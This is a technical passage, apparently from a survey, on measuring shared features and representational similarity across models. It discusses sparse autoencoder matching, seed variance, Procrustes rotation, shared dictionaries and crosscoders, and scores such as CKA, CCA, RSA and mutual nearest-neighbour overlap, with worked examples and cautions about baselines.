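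A low correlation is harder to interpret. Most matched pairs of complex features scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and the two features in a pair often shared a theme but fired most strongly on different examples. In one pair, GPT-4o described the Pythia feature as the word "in" marking a location, and the Mamba feature as "in" marking a time or a location. Most features that scored below about 0.2 had no discernible meaning. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, because a middling score could mean either that the features were different or that they were the same complex feature responding most strongly to different examples.

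### Filtering the pairs, and comparing their arrangement

Under the best-match rule, every feature gets a partner, even if it has no real counterpart. Lan and colleagues tried to remove the bad pairs before measuring anything else. They compared several pairs of transformers that share a tokenizer, including Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and versions of Google's Gemma. After finding each feature's best match over 22,500 to 30,000 tokens of web text, they applied three filters:

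- They dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding.
- They kept a pair only if its two features had at least one word in common among the five tokens that excited each most.
- They removed cases in which several features had claimed the same partner.

Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

Lan and colleagues then asked whether the two models arrange the surviving features in a similar way. For example, if the features for "rage" and "joy" are close together in one dictionary, their partners should be close together in the other. The researchers used two scores that do not change when either dictionary is rotated. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds combinations of coordinates in the two dictionaries that rise and fall together across the pairs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether features that are far apart in one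 dictionary are also far apart in the other. For the baseline, the researchers paired the same features at random.

The SVCCA score between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Both are far above the baseline, but the low RSA score means the distances between features agree much less than their general layout does.

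They also tested groups of features with related meanings, which they called semantic subspaces. These are some of the SVCCA scores for one pair of layers in each family:

| Group | Pythia: features | Pythia: paired / shuffled | Gemma: features | Gemma: paired / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 / 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 / 0.06 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 / 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 / 0.17 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 / 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 / 0.12 |

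Smaller groups get higher scores by chance, as the shuffled values show. The gap between the 0.83 for emotions in Pythia and the 0.59 for time is therefore partly due to group size. For countries in Gemma, 7% of the shuffles scored at least as high as the real pairing, so that result could be due to chance. In a second test, the real groups also scored higher than random groups with the same number of features.

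These results apply only to the pairs that passed the filters, one of which selected features that respond to the same words. They support the claim that features with similar triggers also have similar neighbours, but not that the models share most of their features. Features can also match well individually without being arranged similarly in the two models. Lan and colleagues found that pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03.

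### Features that CLIP shares with other models

A text model and an image model have no common tokens to align. Cornet and colleagues faced this problem with 21 encoders, networks that turn an image or a text into a vector. Some came from vision-language models such as CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder by matching pictures to captions. Others were vision-only models such as DINOv2 or text models such as BERT.

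Their solution was to take one summary vector per input and to treat an image and its caption as the same input. They used 118,287 images from a dataset called COCO, for which people had written descriptions. They then averaged the best-match correlations, but gave more weight to features that fired more often and more strongly:

weighted score = Σ SᵢRᵢ / Σ Sᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the best-match correlation of feature i, and Sᵢ is its total activation over the dataset.

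| From CLIP's image encoder to: | All layers | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 image encoder (vision-language) | 0.446 | 0.278 |
| DINOv2 (vision only) | 0.486 | 0.208 |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.209 | 0.220 |
| BERT (text only) | 0.194 | 0.203 |

Over all layers, CLIP's image features have much more in common with those of other image models than with BERT's. In the last layer, however, BERT matches them about as well as DINOv2 does, even though BERT reads only the captions. The scores are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because Cornet and colleagues weighted the features and recorded their activations before TopK set most of them to zero. The scores also have no obvious ceiling, because the tables compare each SAE with itself, which gives 1 by definition, and not with a retrained SAE.

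Caption quality also affects the result. The average last-layer score from image encoders to text encoders was 0.213 on COCO but 0.119 on a sample from Laion, a dataset whose captions come from the web. A low score between image and text encoders may therefore mean that the captions describe the images poorly.

To find features that some models share and others lack, Cornet and colleagues gave each CLIP feature a second score, which they called comparative sharedness:

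Δ = S × (g² − h²)

where S is the feature's total activation, g is its weakest best-match correlation with any model in the group that should have the feature, and h is its strongest with any model in the group that should not. Squaring favours clear matches. With S equal to 1, a feature with g = 0.6 and h = 0.2 scores 0.32, while one with g = 0.4 and h = 0 scores only 0.16, although the difference between g and h is the same.

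The first group contained the image encoders of two other vision-language models. It also included a second SAE trained on CLIP from another seed, which excludes features that appeared in only one SAE. The second group contained three vision-only models.

The researchers inspected the top 1% of features, 81 out of 8,192. One responded to elephants, zebras and giraffes, which look different but all live in Africa. A feature for zebras alone did not score highly. Others responded to children of a particular age, to different kinds of trains, or to pets doing something unusual, such as wearing a tie. One responded to horses, skis, surfboards and jet skis, which have little in common visually, but English speakers "ride" all of them. When the researchers looked for CLIP image features that text encoders share and vision-only models lack, they found similar types of features.

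The "ride" feature recurs in several separately trained models, so it is not an accident of one seed, but it probably comes from the English in the captions they were all trained on. The models without the feature help identify this common cause, which could not have been found from the matching models alone.

### The ceiling set by retraining

A feature from one model may have no match in another because the second model lacks it, or because the second SAE happened not to find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often the SAE is responsible. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

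Since both SAEs were trained on the same model's activations, the researchers could compare the vectors directly. They matched the features one-to-one twice, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Even with nine SAEs on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

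Some unmatched features were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. An SAE can miss a feature like this even when the model represents it, so a feature's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

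In the worked example with artefacts, failing to find a feature in an independent second model lowered confidence from 0.80 to 0.50. If the second SAE finds a real feature only 40% of the time instead of 80%, the same failure lowers confidence only to 0.75.

The overlap depends heavily on how researchers build and train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced it, while longer training increased it. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also reports less overlap with larger dictionaries. Across seeds, 91.8% of features matched with a dictionary of 512, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, though k was also larger for the last of these.

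A cross-architecture score needs a reference from a single model. If 35% of features match between a transformer and a state-space model, the result looks weak on its own, but much stronger if only 42% match between two SAEs trained on the same transformer. The reference has to use the same dictionary size, sparsity, amount of training, matching rule and threshold as the cross-architecture comparison. In one of Lan and colleagues' tests, SAEs that differed only in seed had an average SVCCA score of 0.376 for the same layer. That score is not a fair reference for their main Pythia comparison, because those SAEs had trained on 100 million tokens and the public SAEs in the main comparison had trained on about 8 billion.

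Average overlap can also hide differences between features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined five models in which one direction dominates the activations. Between 47% and 63% of all features recurred across seeds, but only 5–11% of the 50 ranked most important did. Each SAE had divided the dominant direction differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found, across a large set of models and SAE types, that stable features carry most of the signal needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The two findings seem to conflict, though they may be compatible if the ranking in the five models mostly picked out pieces of the dominant direction. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that a model's most important features are the ones that will recur.

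To make SAEs more consistent, *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each encoder vector to its decoder vector during training. It attributes part of the instability to the fact that the two can otherwise vary separately. *SharedSAE* (2026) avoids matching by training a single dictionary on several models. According to the paper, matching by correlation requires a shared tokenizer and pairs only a minority of features.

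Researchers can also test whether matched features affect the model's output in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many pairs pass such a test, as well as how many have similar vectors. In DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

Conversely, a shared seed can make agreement look too high. The DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in it had started from the same seed. Other researchers had used this collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think those positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

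### Rotation between training runs

When researchers retrain the model as well as the SAE, the coordinates change too. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that transformers of the same design, trained from different seeds, have nearly the same internal activity except for a random rotation. In the example with curves along (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other, a quarter turn would align the two directions.

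The standard way to find such a rotation is orthogonal Procrustes analysis. The researcher runs the same inputs through both models and puts their activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per input. The aim is to find the matrix R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖²

where the bars mean the sum of all squared entries, and R may rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of XᵀY, which writes it as UΣVᵀ. The best R is then UVᵀ.

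McCann tested this on nine Pythia-70m models and on a toy transformer with 104,000 parameters. He trained an SAE on one model, used it to reconstruct the activations of another, and measured the explained variance. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than always guessing the average activation scores 0. In Pythia, the average scores at different layers ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, and most were negative. After rotation, they rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations.

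The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for shared features than they seem. In the toy model, McCann gave the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and its explained variance was still 0.94 to 0.98. An SAE can evidently reconstruct data with roughly the right mean and covariance even if the features don't mean the same thing. The correlations between individual features are more informative. In Pythia, they averaged between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. After rotation, 15–51% of features had correlations above 0.5, depending on the layer. Rotation clearly reduces the disagreement, but a large part of it remains.

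Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any rotation, the dictionary vectors of different Pythia models already had an average best-match cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at the middle layers. If one dictionary were a randomly rotated copy of another, with 4,096 vectors in 512 dimensions, the average would be only about 0.16. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random weights and changed little, since McCann trained them on activations from only 65,536 tokens. The high cosines would then come from the starting weights, as in the problem with Gemma Scope.

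McCann, an independent researcher, also presented the work in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*. The result comes from one person's work on two small designs, and McCann acknowledges in the post that nobody has tested it on models with 10 billion or more parameters. McCann also wrongly lists Lan and colleagues among those who rely on the cosine similarity of dictionary vectors. They paired features by activation and then used scores that rotation does not affect. The criticism therefore does not apply to their results, or to the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, which used only correlations between activations.

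Procrustes analysis is also less useful when the architectures differ. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* lists its requirements: equal dimensions, a linear relation between the two spaces, and known correspondences between their points. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M both have 768 dimensions, so a researcher could calculate the best rotation between them. But there is no particular reason to expect their spaces to differ only by a rotation, so a poor fit would not show that their features are different.

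## Training one feature dictionary on several models

Two SAEs can divide up the same activity differently, so researchers who train them separately and then match their features miss some of the features that two models share. Researchers can instead train one dictionary to describe several models at once. Entry 57 is then the same entry for every model, so no matching is needed. But this training rewards the agreement that researchers want to measure.

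### Universal Sparse Autoencoders

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on three image models. DINOv2 had learned from images alone, SigLIP had learned to match images with captions, and the third, called ViT, had learned to classify photographs. All three are vision transformers, so they differ more in training than in design.

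Each model i has its own encoder E_i, offset b_i and decoder D_i, but the code z in the middle is common to all of them. If x_i is model i's activation for part of an image, then:

- encode one model: z = TopK( E_i (x_i − b_i) )
- decode every model: x̂_j = D_j z, for each model j
- loss: L = Σ_j ‖x_j − x̂_j‖

In the earlier example, the two models represent curves along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a curve of strength 5 produces the activations (5, 0) and (0, 5). The first model's encoder turns (5, 0) into a curve score of 5. The two decoders multiply this score by (1, 0) and (0, 1), which recovers both activations even though the models use different coordinates.

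One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw one of the three models at random, say SigLIP, and take a batch of images.
2. Use SigLIP's encoder to turn its activations into codes.
3. Use all three decoders to predict all three models' activations from those codes.
4. Add up the three errors.
5. Adjust SigLIP's encoder and decoder to reduce the total, and leave the other two models' encoders and decoders unchanged.

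SigLIP's decoder affects only SigLIP's reconstruction error, so it learns only to reconstruct SigLIP's activations. SigLIP's encoder affects the reconstruction errors of all three models, so it learns to produce codes that the other models' decoders can also use. Training therefore encourages agreement between the models through their encoders.

SAEs trained on one model each explained about 80% of the variance in DINOv2 and 70% in SigLIP and ViT. With the shared dictionary, each model's own code reconstructed its activations best, but the other models' codes also did better than predicting the average activation.

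More than 1,000 of the features fired about equally often in all three models. This is weak evidence of sharing, because a feature could fire on 500 image patches in each model without any patch in common. A stricter measure is the share of a feature's firings in one model that also occur in the other two, which was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP. Thasarathan and colleagues also found that features that fired more often in all three models at once contributed more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. However, both quantities rise when a feature fires more often, so part of this correlation would appear regardless of what the models had in common.

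### SharedSAE

*SharedSAE*, from September 2026, trained one feature dictionary on four small language models: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Their tokenizers split text differently, so the researchers cut each text into short windows that end at the same place for all four models, and recorded each model's activation at the end of each window.

Each model's encoder scores all 32,768 features. The method scales the four sets of scores to the same overall size, adds them, and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. Without the scaling, Gemma's scores would make up 93% of the total because its activations are so large. Each model keeps its own strengths for the selected features, and these strengths form a code that must reconstruct the activations of all four models. In half of the training steps, the method instead selects the features for all four models using the scores of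 one model, drawn at random. This prepares the dictionary for normal use, when the method selects each model's features using only that model's scores.

When active features were selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained 0.803 of the variance on average, compared with 0.831 for dedicated sparse autoencoders. A Universal Sparse Autoencoder explained 0.760 on the same data.

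The researchers counted a model as using a feature if the feature was active on at least 0.1% of tokens. By this rule, 10,776 features were used by all four models, 1,650 by two or three, and 1,144 by only one. The other 19,190 fell below the threshold in every model. On a typical token, about 59 of the 128 features active in each model were common to all four. These shared features alone explained 72.5% of the variance.

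### One shared space, then one dictionary

In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (August 2026), Kim, Mun and Han first built a shared space of 3,072 dimensions for Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. Each model has a pair of linear adapters, one to write into the space and one to read from it. The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models and pulls together activations for the same text. The researchers then froze the space and connected a fifth model, OLMo 2, by training only its adapters.

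They then trained an ordinary SAE in the shared space, using activations from the first four models and no information about which model each came from. For any two of the five models, the sets of 32 active features on the same text had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.59 to 0.61. Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so 0.6 means that the two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features.

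Kim and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the models and measured how much worse the models predicted the next token. The loss rose by 0.19 to 0.40 with the shared SAE and by 0.06 to 0.13 with dedicated ones. They describe this as keeping 94–99% of the dedicated SAEs' usefulness, on a scale where zero is a model with the activation erased. Erasing the activation raises the loss by 4.5 to 8.7, so even a fivefold difference in added loss looks small on that scale.

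### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, and researchers have mostly used them to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. A crosscoder encodes two models together. It averages their scores for each feature before applying TopK, so a feature has a single strength for both models, and correlating strengths between the models would be pointless. Researchers compare the lengths of the feature's two decoder vectors instead:

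R = ‖d_A‖ / ( ‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖ )

An R near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and an R near 1 means the feature contributes almost only to model A. For example, if the lengths are 0.9 for model A and 0.1 for model B, R is 0.9.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, made the first comparisons across architectures, pairing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features because only a limited number of features can be active at once, and a feature that reduces the error in both models lowers the loss more than one that helps only one model. To counter this, the researchers reserved part of the dictionary for each model and fixed those features' decoder vectors for the other model at zero. On Llama and Qwen, this version and the ordinary crosscoder both explained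 81.7% of the variance. In this design, the researchers set the number of shared features when they divide the dictionary, so that number isn't a finding.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared a standard transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Both had five layers and were trained on the same data. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and learned 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the standard model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. A feature counted as shared if the shorter of its two decoder vectors was at least 60% as long as the longer one.

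An earlier version labelled many features as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the ordinary loss "overestimates shared structure". This evidence doesn't support the conclusion, because the same feature can have decoder vectors with a cosine near zero in separately trained models. To fix the problem, they forced some features to have identical decoder vectors in both models, which guarantees a cosine of 1 and so can't confirm that those features are shared.

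| Method | Models joined | Reconstruction | Features shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Sparse Autoencoders | DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT | On SharedSAE's four models: 0.760, dedicated 0.831 | All three fire together on 27–34% of firings |
| SharedSAE | Qwen3, Llama, OLMo, Gemma | 0.803, dedicated 0.831 | 79% of regularly used features serve all four models |
| Adapter pairs | Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2, Falcon3, OLMo | Added loss 0.19–0.40, dedicated 0.06–0.13 | About 24 of 32 active features, for any two models |
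| Crosscoder with reserved features | Llama–Qwen, GPT-OSS–DeepSeek | 0.817 for Llama–Qwen; an ordinary crosscoder on SharedSAE's models: 0.574, dedicated 0.831 | Set in advance |
| Crosscoder with tied features | Standard and mixture-of-experts transformers | 0.87 | 82% of features |

The last column mixes different measures, so it can't be used to rank the methods. The crosscoder's 0.574 is low mainly because it explained only 0.233 of the variance in Gemma.

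### Can the training create the agreement?

A loss that rewards shared features might produce them even if the models have little in common. This effect is limited when each encoder selects features for new text using only its own model's activations. If Llama's activations contained no information about nationality, no encoder could make a nationality feature fire on the right text. Agreement under these conditions is good evidence that both models contain the information.

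A shared feature in a jointly trained dictionary is weaker evidence that both models have that feature. Suppose model A has one direction for African animals, and model B has separate directions for zebras, elephants and giraffes. The dictionary's encoder for B can add the three together to get a score that rises and falls with A's. The dictionary would then contain a shared feature for African animals, although an SAE trained on B alone might not learn that feature.

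Thasarathan and colleagues checked whether the shared features also appear in dedicated SAEs, which are each trained on one model. When they paired the shared features one-to-one with those of each dedicated SAE, 23% of the shared features for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5, while no random vectors did. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training discovers features that separate training misses. Some of the unmatched features could instead be combinations like the one for African animals. Retraining a dedicated SAE with a different seed would show how many are missing only because of the seed.

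#### Correlation with the zeros kept

*SharedSAE* also tests whether a feature has similar strengths in different models when each model chooses alone. The correlation includes positions where only one model fires. To see why this matters, suppose a feature has these strengths at ten positions:

- model A: 1, 2, 3, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0
- model B: 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0

The correlation is 1 across the three positions where both models have nonzero activations. Across all ten positions it is −0.34, because each model's strongest activations occur where the other's are zero.

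With the zeros kept, the median correlation was 0.785 when each model chose alone and 0.901 when they chose together. The difference was far larger for SPARC, an earlier method in which the models always choose together during training: its median was 0.937 when they chose together and zero when each chose alone. The models still agreed on a core of about 7,600 frequently used SPARC features, but the joint result alone would not have shown their disagreement elsewhere.

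Selecting features separately for each model during the test removes the other models' influence on that selection, but not the effect of having trained the encoders together.

#### Best matches between separate dictionaries

For comparison, the researchers applied the best-match rule to dedicated SAEs for the same four models. The median was only 0.428, and no one-to-one matching could have scored higher.

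Joint training clearly produces more agreement than training SAEs separately and matching their features afterwards. This could be because it finds shared features that separate SAEs miss, or because it creates the agreement. Two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds had a median best-match correlation of 0.770, slightly below the shared dictionary's 0.785 across different models. Four different models are unlikely to resemble each other more than Qwen3 resembles itself, so joint training must at least remove the differences that come from training SAEs separately.

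A more direct test is to switch off the part of the loss that makes one model's code reconstruct the others. In an earlier, smaller run, this lowered the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698, while each model's reconstruction of itself barely changed. Some of the agreement therefore comes from that part of the loss. Even with it switched off, training still pushed the models toward agreement, because they had to use the same selected features.

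#### Adding a model to a frozen dictionary

The researchers also left out each model in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three, froze it, and fitted only an encoder and decoder for the missing model. The median correlation was again 0.785. They then attached Qwen3.5-2B to the four-model dictionary. Three-quarters of this model's blocks use linear attention rather than standard attention, so its design differs more from the original four models' designs than those differ from each other. Qwen3.5-2B reached 97% of its dedicated SAE's explained variance, and the median correlation was 0.784.

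A frozen dictionary can't change to suit a new model. But the new encoder can still combine several of that model's own features to imitate an existing entry, so the African-animals problem remains.

#### Mismatched inputs

Shuffling the trained SharedSAE features among others of similar frequency gave correlations of about zero. This rules out coincidence, but the shuffle can't measure how much training contributed to the agreement because it doesn't retrain the dictionary. To measure that, researchers could train another dictionary on mismatched texts, with Qwen3 processing one passage while Llama processes another, and then test it on matched texts. Any agreement in that test would be a better baseline for the procedure than zero.

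Mismatched texts are also useful for testing a dictionary after training. Kim and colleagues compare their SAE overlap of about 0.6 with a random overlap of 0.001, but some features are more common than others, and those will coincide even on unrelated texts. They used mismatched texts to test another tool, which describes an activation in words and then rebuilds it from the description. The rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.85 with the right activation and about 0.33 with one from an unrelated text. A similar control for the SAE might well give a baseline far above 0.001.

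#### Room for model-specific features

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the bias towards shared features on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two models. Every type of crosscoder learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving space for them reduced the delay and helped the crosscoder find more of them, but usually caused more false alarms, including shared concepts that it listed as exclusive.

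On the real models, the crosscoder with reserved space found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, several narrower features for Chinese political positions, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The ordinary crosscoder found only the Party-alignment feature, in a less exclusive form. The Party-alignment feature appeared in all five training runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the narrower features in two or three. Calling a feature exclusive to Qwen means only that no direction in Llama corresponds to it under a linear map, so Llama may still represent the same concept.

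SharedSAE reserves no space for features specific to one model, and only 24 of its entries responded in just one. The four models may have more idiosyncratic features than this count suggests, because the training loss did little to favor including them in the dictionary. Some missing features may account for part of the variance that the dedicated SAEs explain and SharedSAE does not. Short tests, however, can make shared features look idiosyncratic. Of 1,397 features that only one model seemed to use over 20,000 tokens, 497 proved to be shared over 100,000, and only 305 still seemed specific to one model.

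### Examples chosen for their agreement

Kim and colleagues illustrate their shared SAE with two features, one for cardinal numbers and one for nationalities. For each feature, they compared the texts that activated it most in different models, and found overlaps of 0.85 and 0.82. The median overlap was 0.569 across 590 candidate features, which make up less than 2% of the dictionary, and only a tenth of the candidates scored above 0.778. The researchers state that they chose their examples from the high-overlap group before reading the texts, so the examples are not typical even of the 590.

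How the examples were selected matters because the best ones look much the same whether agreement is common or rare. If only 5% of a dictionary's 32,768 features matched well across models, researchers could still choose from more than 1,600 good examples. They could use a random sample to estimate how common agreement is, but the 590 candidates can't serve that purpose unless the researchers chose them without regard to agreement.

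A similar caution applies to a result in *SharedSAE*. The paper labelled 90 features separately from each model's most activating texts, and the concept was the same for all four models in 88 cases. But most of the features in the pool it drew from had been chosen partly because they correlated highly between models.

Kim and colleagues also screened the models before building the shared space, by testing whether a linear map from each candidate's activations to Llama's could identify the right text among 4,096. Four candidates succeeded more than 98% of the time and were included. The other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, succeeded less than 5% of the time and were excluded. The overlap of about 0.6 is therefore an estimate for models that had already passed a test of similarity to Llama. A model that failed the test could still share features with the others, and SharedSAE did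 include a smaller Gemma 3 model.

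## Measuring the similarity of whole representation spaces

Many claims that models converge are based on comparing whole representation spaces rather than individual features. A layer's representation space is the set of its activations for all the test inputs. Researchers feed the same inputs to two models and compute a single score for how similarly the two spaces arrange them, for instance whether both place photographs of cats near photographs of dogs and far from photographs of cars. These scores take little compute because they need no sparse autoencoder (SAE) and no rule for matching features. But a high score doesn't show that the models share any given feature.

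### Which differences to ignore

A useful similarity score has to ignore arbitrary differences between two layers, such as the order of their neurons. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey the differences that scores can ignore. The most limited is a reordering of the neurons. A rotation or reflection can mix neurons together but keeps every distance and angle between inputs. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and squeeze others, which changes distances and angles. Many scores also ignore overall scale, and most ignore a constant shift because researchers subtract the average activation first.

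A similarity score can ignore too many kinds of difference between two spaces. In some word embeddings, each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from dark to bright. If another model mixed these axes, a score that ignores rotation would miss the difference.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that a similarity score should not ignore every invertible linear map, even though the next layer of a network could undo it. Networks trained from different seeds agree on the directions along which inputs vary most, and a score that ignores stretching gives these no more weight than directions with almost no variation. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such a score is also the same for any linearly independent activations, so with 1,000 photographs and 1,024 neurons, a trained layer and a table of random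 numbers would get the same score.

### Five scores

Let X and Y be matrices of two models' activations, with a row for each of n inputs, a column for each neuron, and each column's average subtracted. Double bars around a matrix mean the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues recommend, is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

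CKA has an equivalent, more intuitive definition. For each model, the dot products between each pair of inputs' activations form an n-by-n table of similarities. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations:

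CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

where p is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. The SVCCA score that Lan and colleagues used is a version that first drops directions with little variation.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which they also used, correlates the distances between all pairs of inputs in the two models:

RSA = rank correlation of d_X(i, j) with d_Y(i, j), over all pairs i, j

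A rank correlation replaces each distance with its position in the order from shortest to longest.

The Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation R, or ‖XR − Y‖. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* turns it into a score:

Procrustes score = 1 − ‖XR − Y‖ / ‖Y‖

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) compares only the inputs closest to each input. If N_X(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in the first model, and N_Y(i) is the same for the second, then

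mKNN = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

| Score | Ignores | What a high value permits one to say |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Rotation, overall scale | Inputs that are similar in one model tend to be similar in the other, mainly along the directions of greatest variation |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | A linear map can rebuild most directions of one space from the other, provided inputs far outnumber neurons |
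| RSA | Rotation, overall scale, anything else that keeps the order of distances | Both models rank pairs of inputs from most to least similar in nearly the same order |
| Procrustes | Rotation (and scale, if the researcher rescales first) | One space can turn to lie almost on top of the other |
| mKNN | Anything that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours | The closest inputs to a given input are mostly the same in both models |

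### Four photographs in two models

For illustration, suppose two models with two neurons each place four photographs as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (−4, 3) | (−4, 3) |
| Dog | (−4, −3) | (−4, −3) |
| Car | (4, 3) | (4, −3) |
| Bus | (4, −3) | (4, 3) |

In both models, the photographs form a rectangle 8 wide and 6 high, but the car and the bus have swapped corners. With k = 1, the neighbour overlap is a perfect 1, because in both models the cat and the dog are nearest to each other, as are the car and the bus. The longer distances differ. The cat is 8 from the car and 10 from the bus in model A, and these distances are reversed in model B.

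CKA picks up this disagreement. In model A, the dot products of the cat's activation with those of the cat, dog, car and bus are 25, 7, −7 and −25. In model B they are 25, 7, −25 and −7. The other rows of each table contain the same numbers in a different order, so one row is enough:

CKA = (625 + 49 + 175 + 175) / (625 + 49 + 49 + 625) = 0.76

A second comparison is between model A and a copy of it with the vertical axis stretched tenfold. In the copy, the cat and dog are 60 apart, so the cat's nearest neighbour is the car.

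| Score | A and B | A and stretched A |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| CCA | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes, after rescaling to equal size | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| mKNN, k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

CCA gives the stretched copy a perfect score, while the neighbour overlap gives it zero. The overlap also depends on k. With k = 2, the overlap between A and B drops to 0.5. With k = 3, it is 1 for any two models, because each photograph has only three possible neighbours.

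High values on two similarity scores are not always separate evidence. For example, *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to a form of RSA under certain conditions.

Scores can also depend on a model's design. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, such as convolutional and deconvolutional layers, so for these layers it interprets only differences between scores, such as whether layer a or layer b is closer to layer c. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), both SVCCA and CKA grouped recurrent networks by architecture on three simple tasks. A CKA score between different architectures therefore needs a reference score, as feature matching does.

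### Choices that move the score

Two researchers can apply the same score to the same models and still report different numbers.

Similarity scores depend partly on which layers are compared. A model may have dozens of layers, and nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. Some researchers compare every pair and report the highest score, which raises the result even for unrelated models because a high score is more likely to occur by chance among many pairs. Others choose a layer beforehand, often the middle one, and may miss the layers where the models agree most.

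Language models produce one activation per token, while these scores need one per input, so researchers usually average over the tokens. Huh and colleagues tried using only the last token and found no strong agreement between language and vision models. When they added a prompt asking what the image showed and then used the last token, the scores were similar to those from averaging but slightly lower.

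The number of inputs changes what neighbour overlap measures. Among 1,000 varied photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph might be the only other dogs in the set. Among a million, they might be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, a much finer distinction for two models to agree on. CKA and CCA scores depend on the number of inputs relative to the number of neurons, since wide layers can score well by chance when there are few inputs.

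Even subtracting the average activation affects measured similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) reports that subtracting the average and then rescaling every activation to length 1 increased neighbour overlap for every pair of models on a set of captioned photographs, by up to about 0.06.

### The original Platonic measurements

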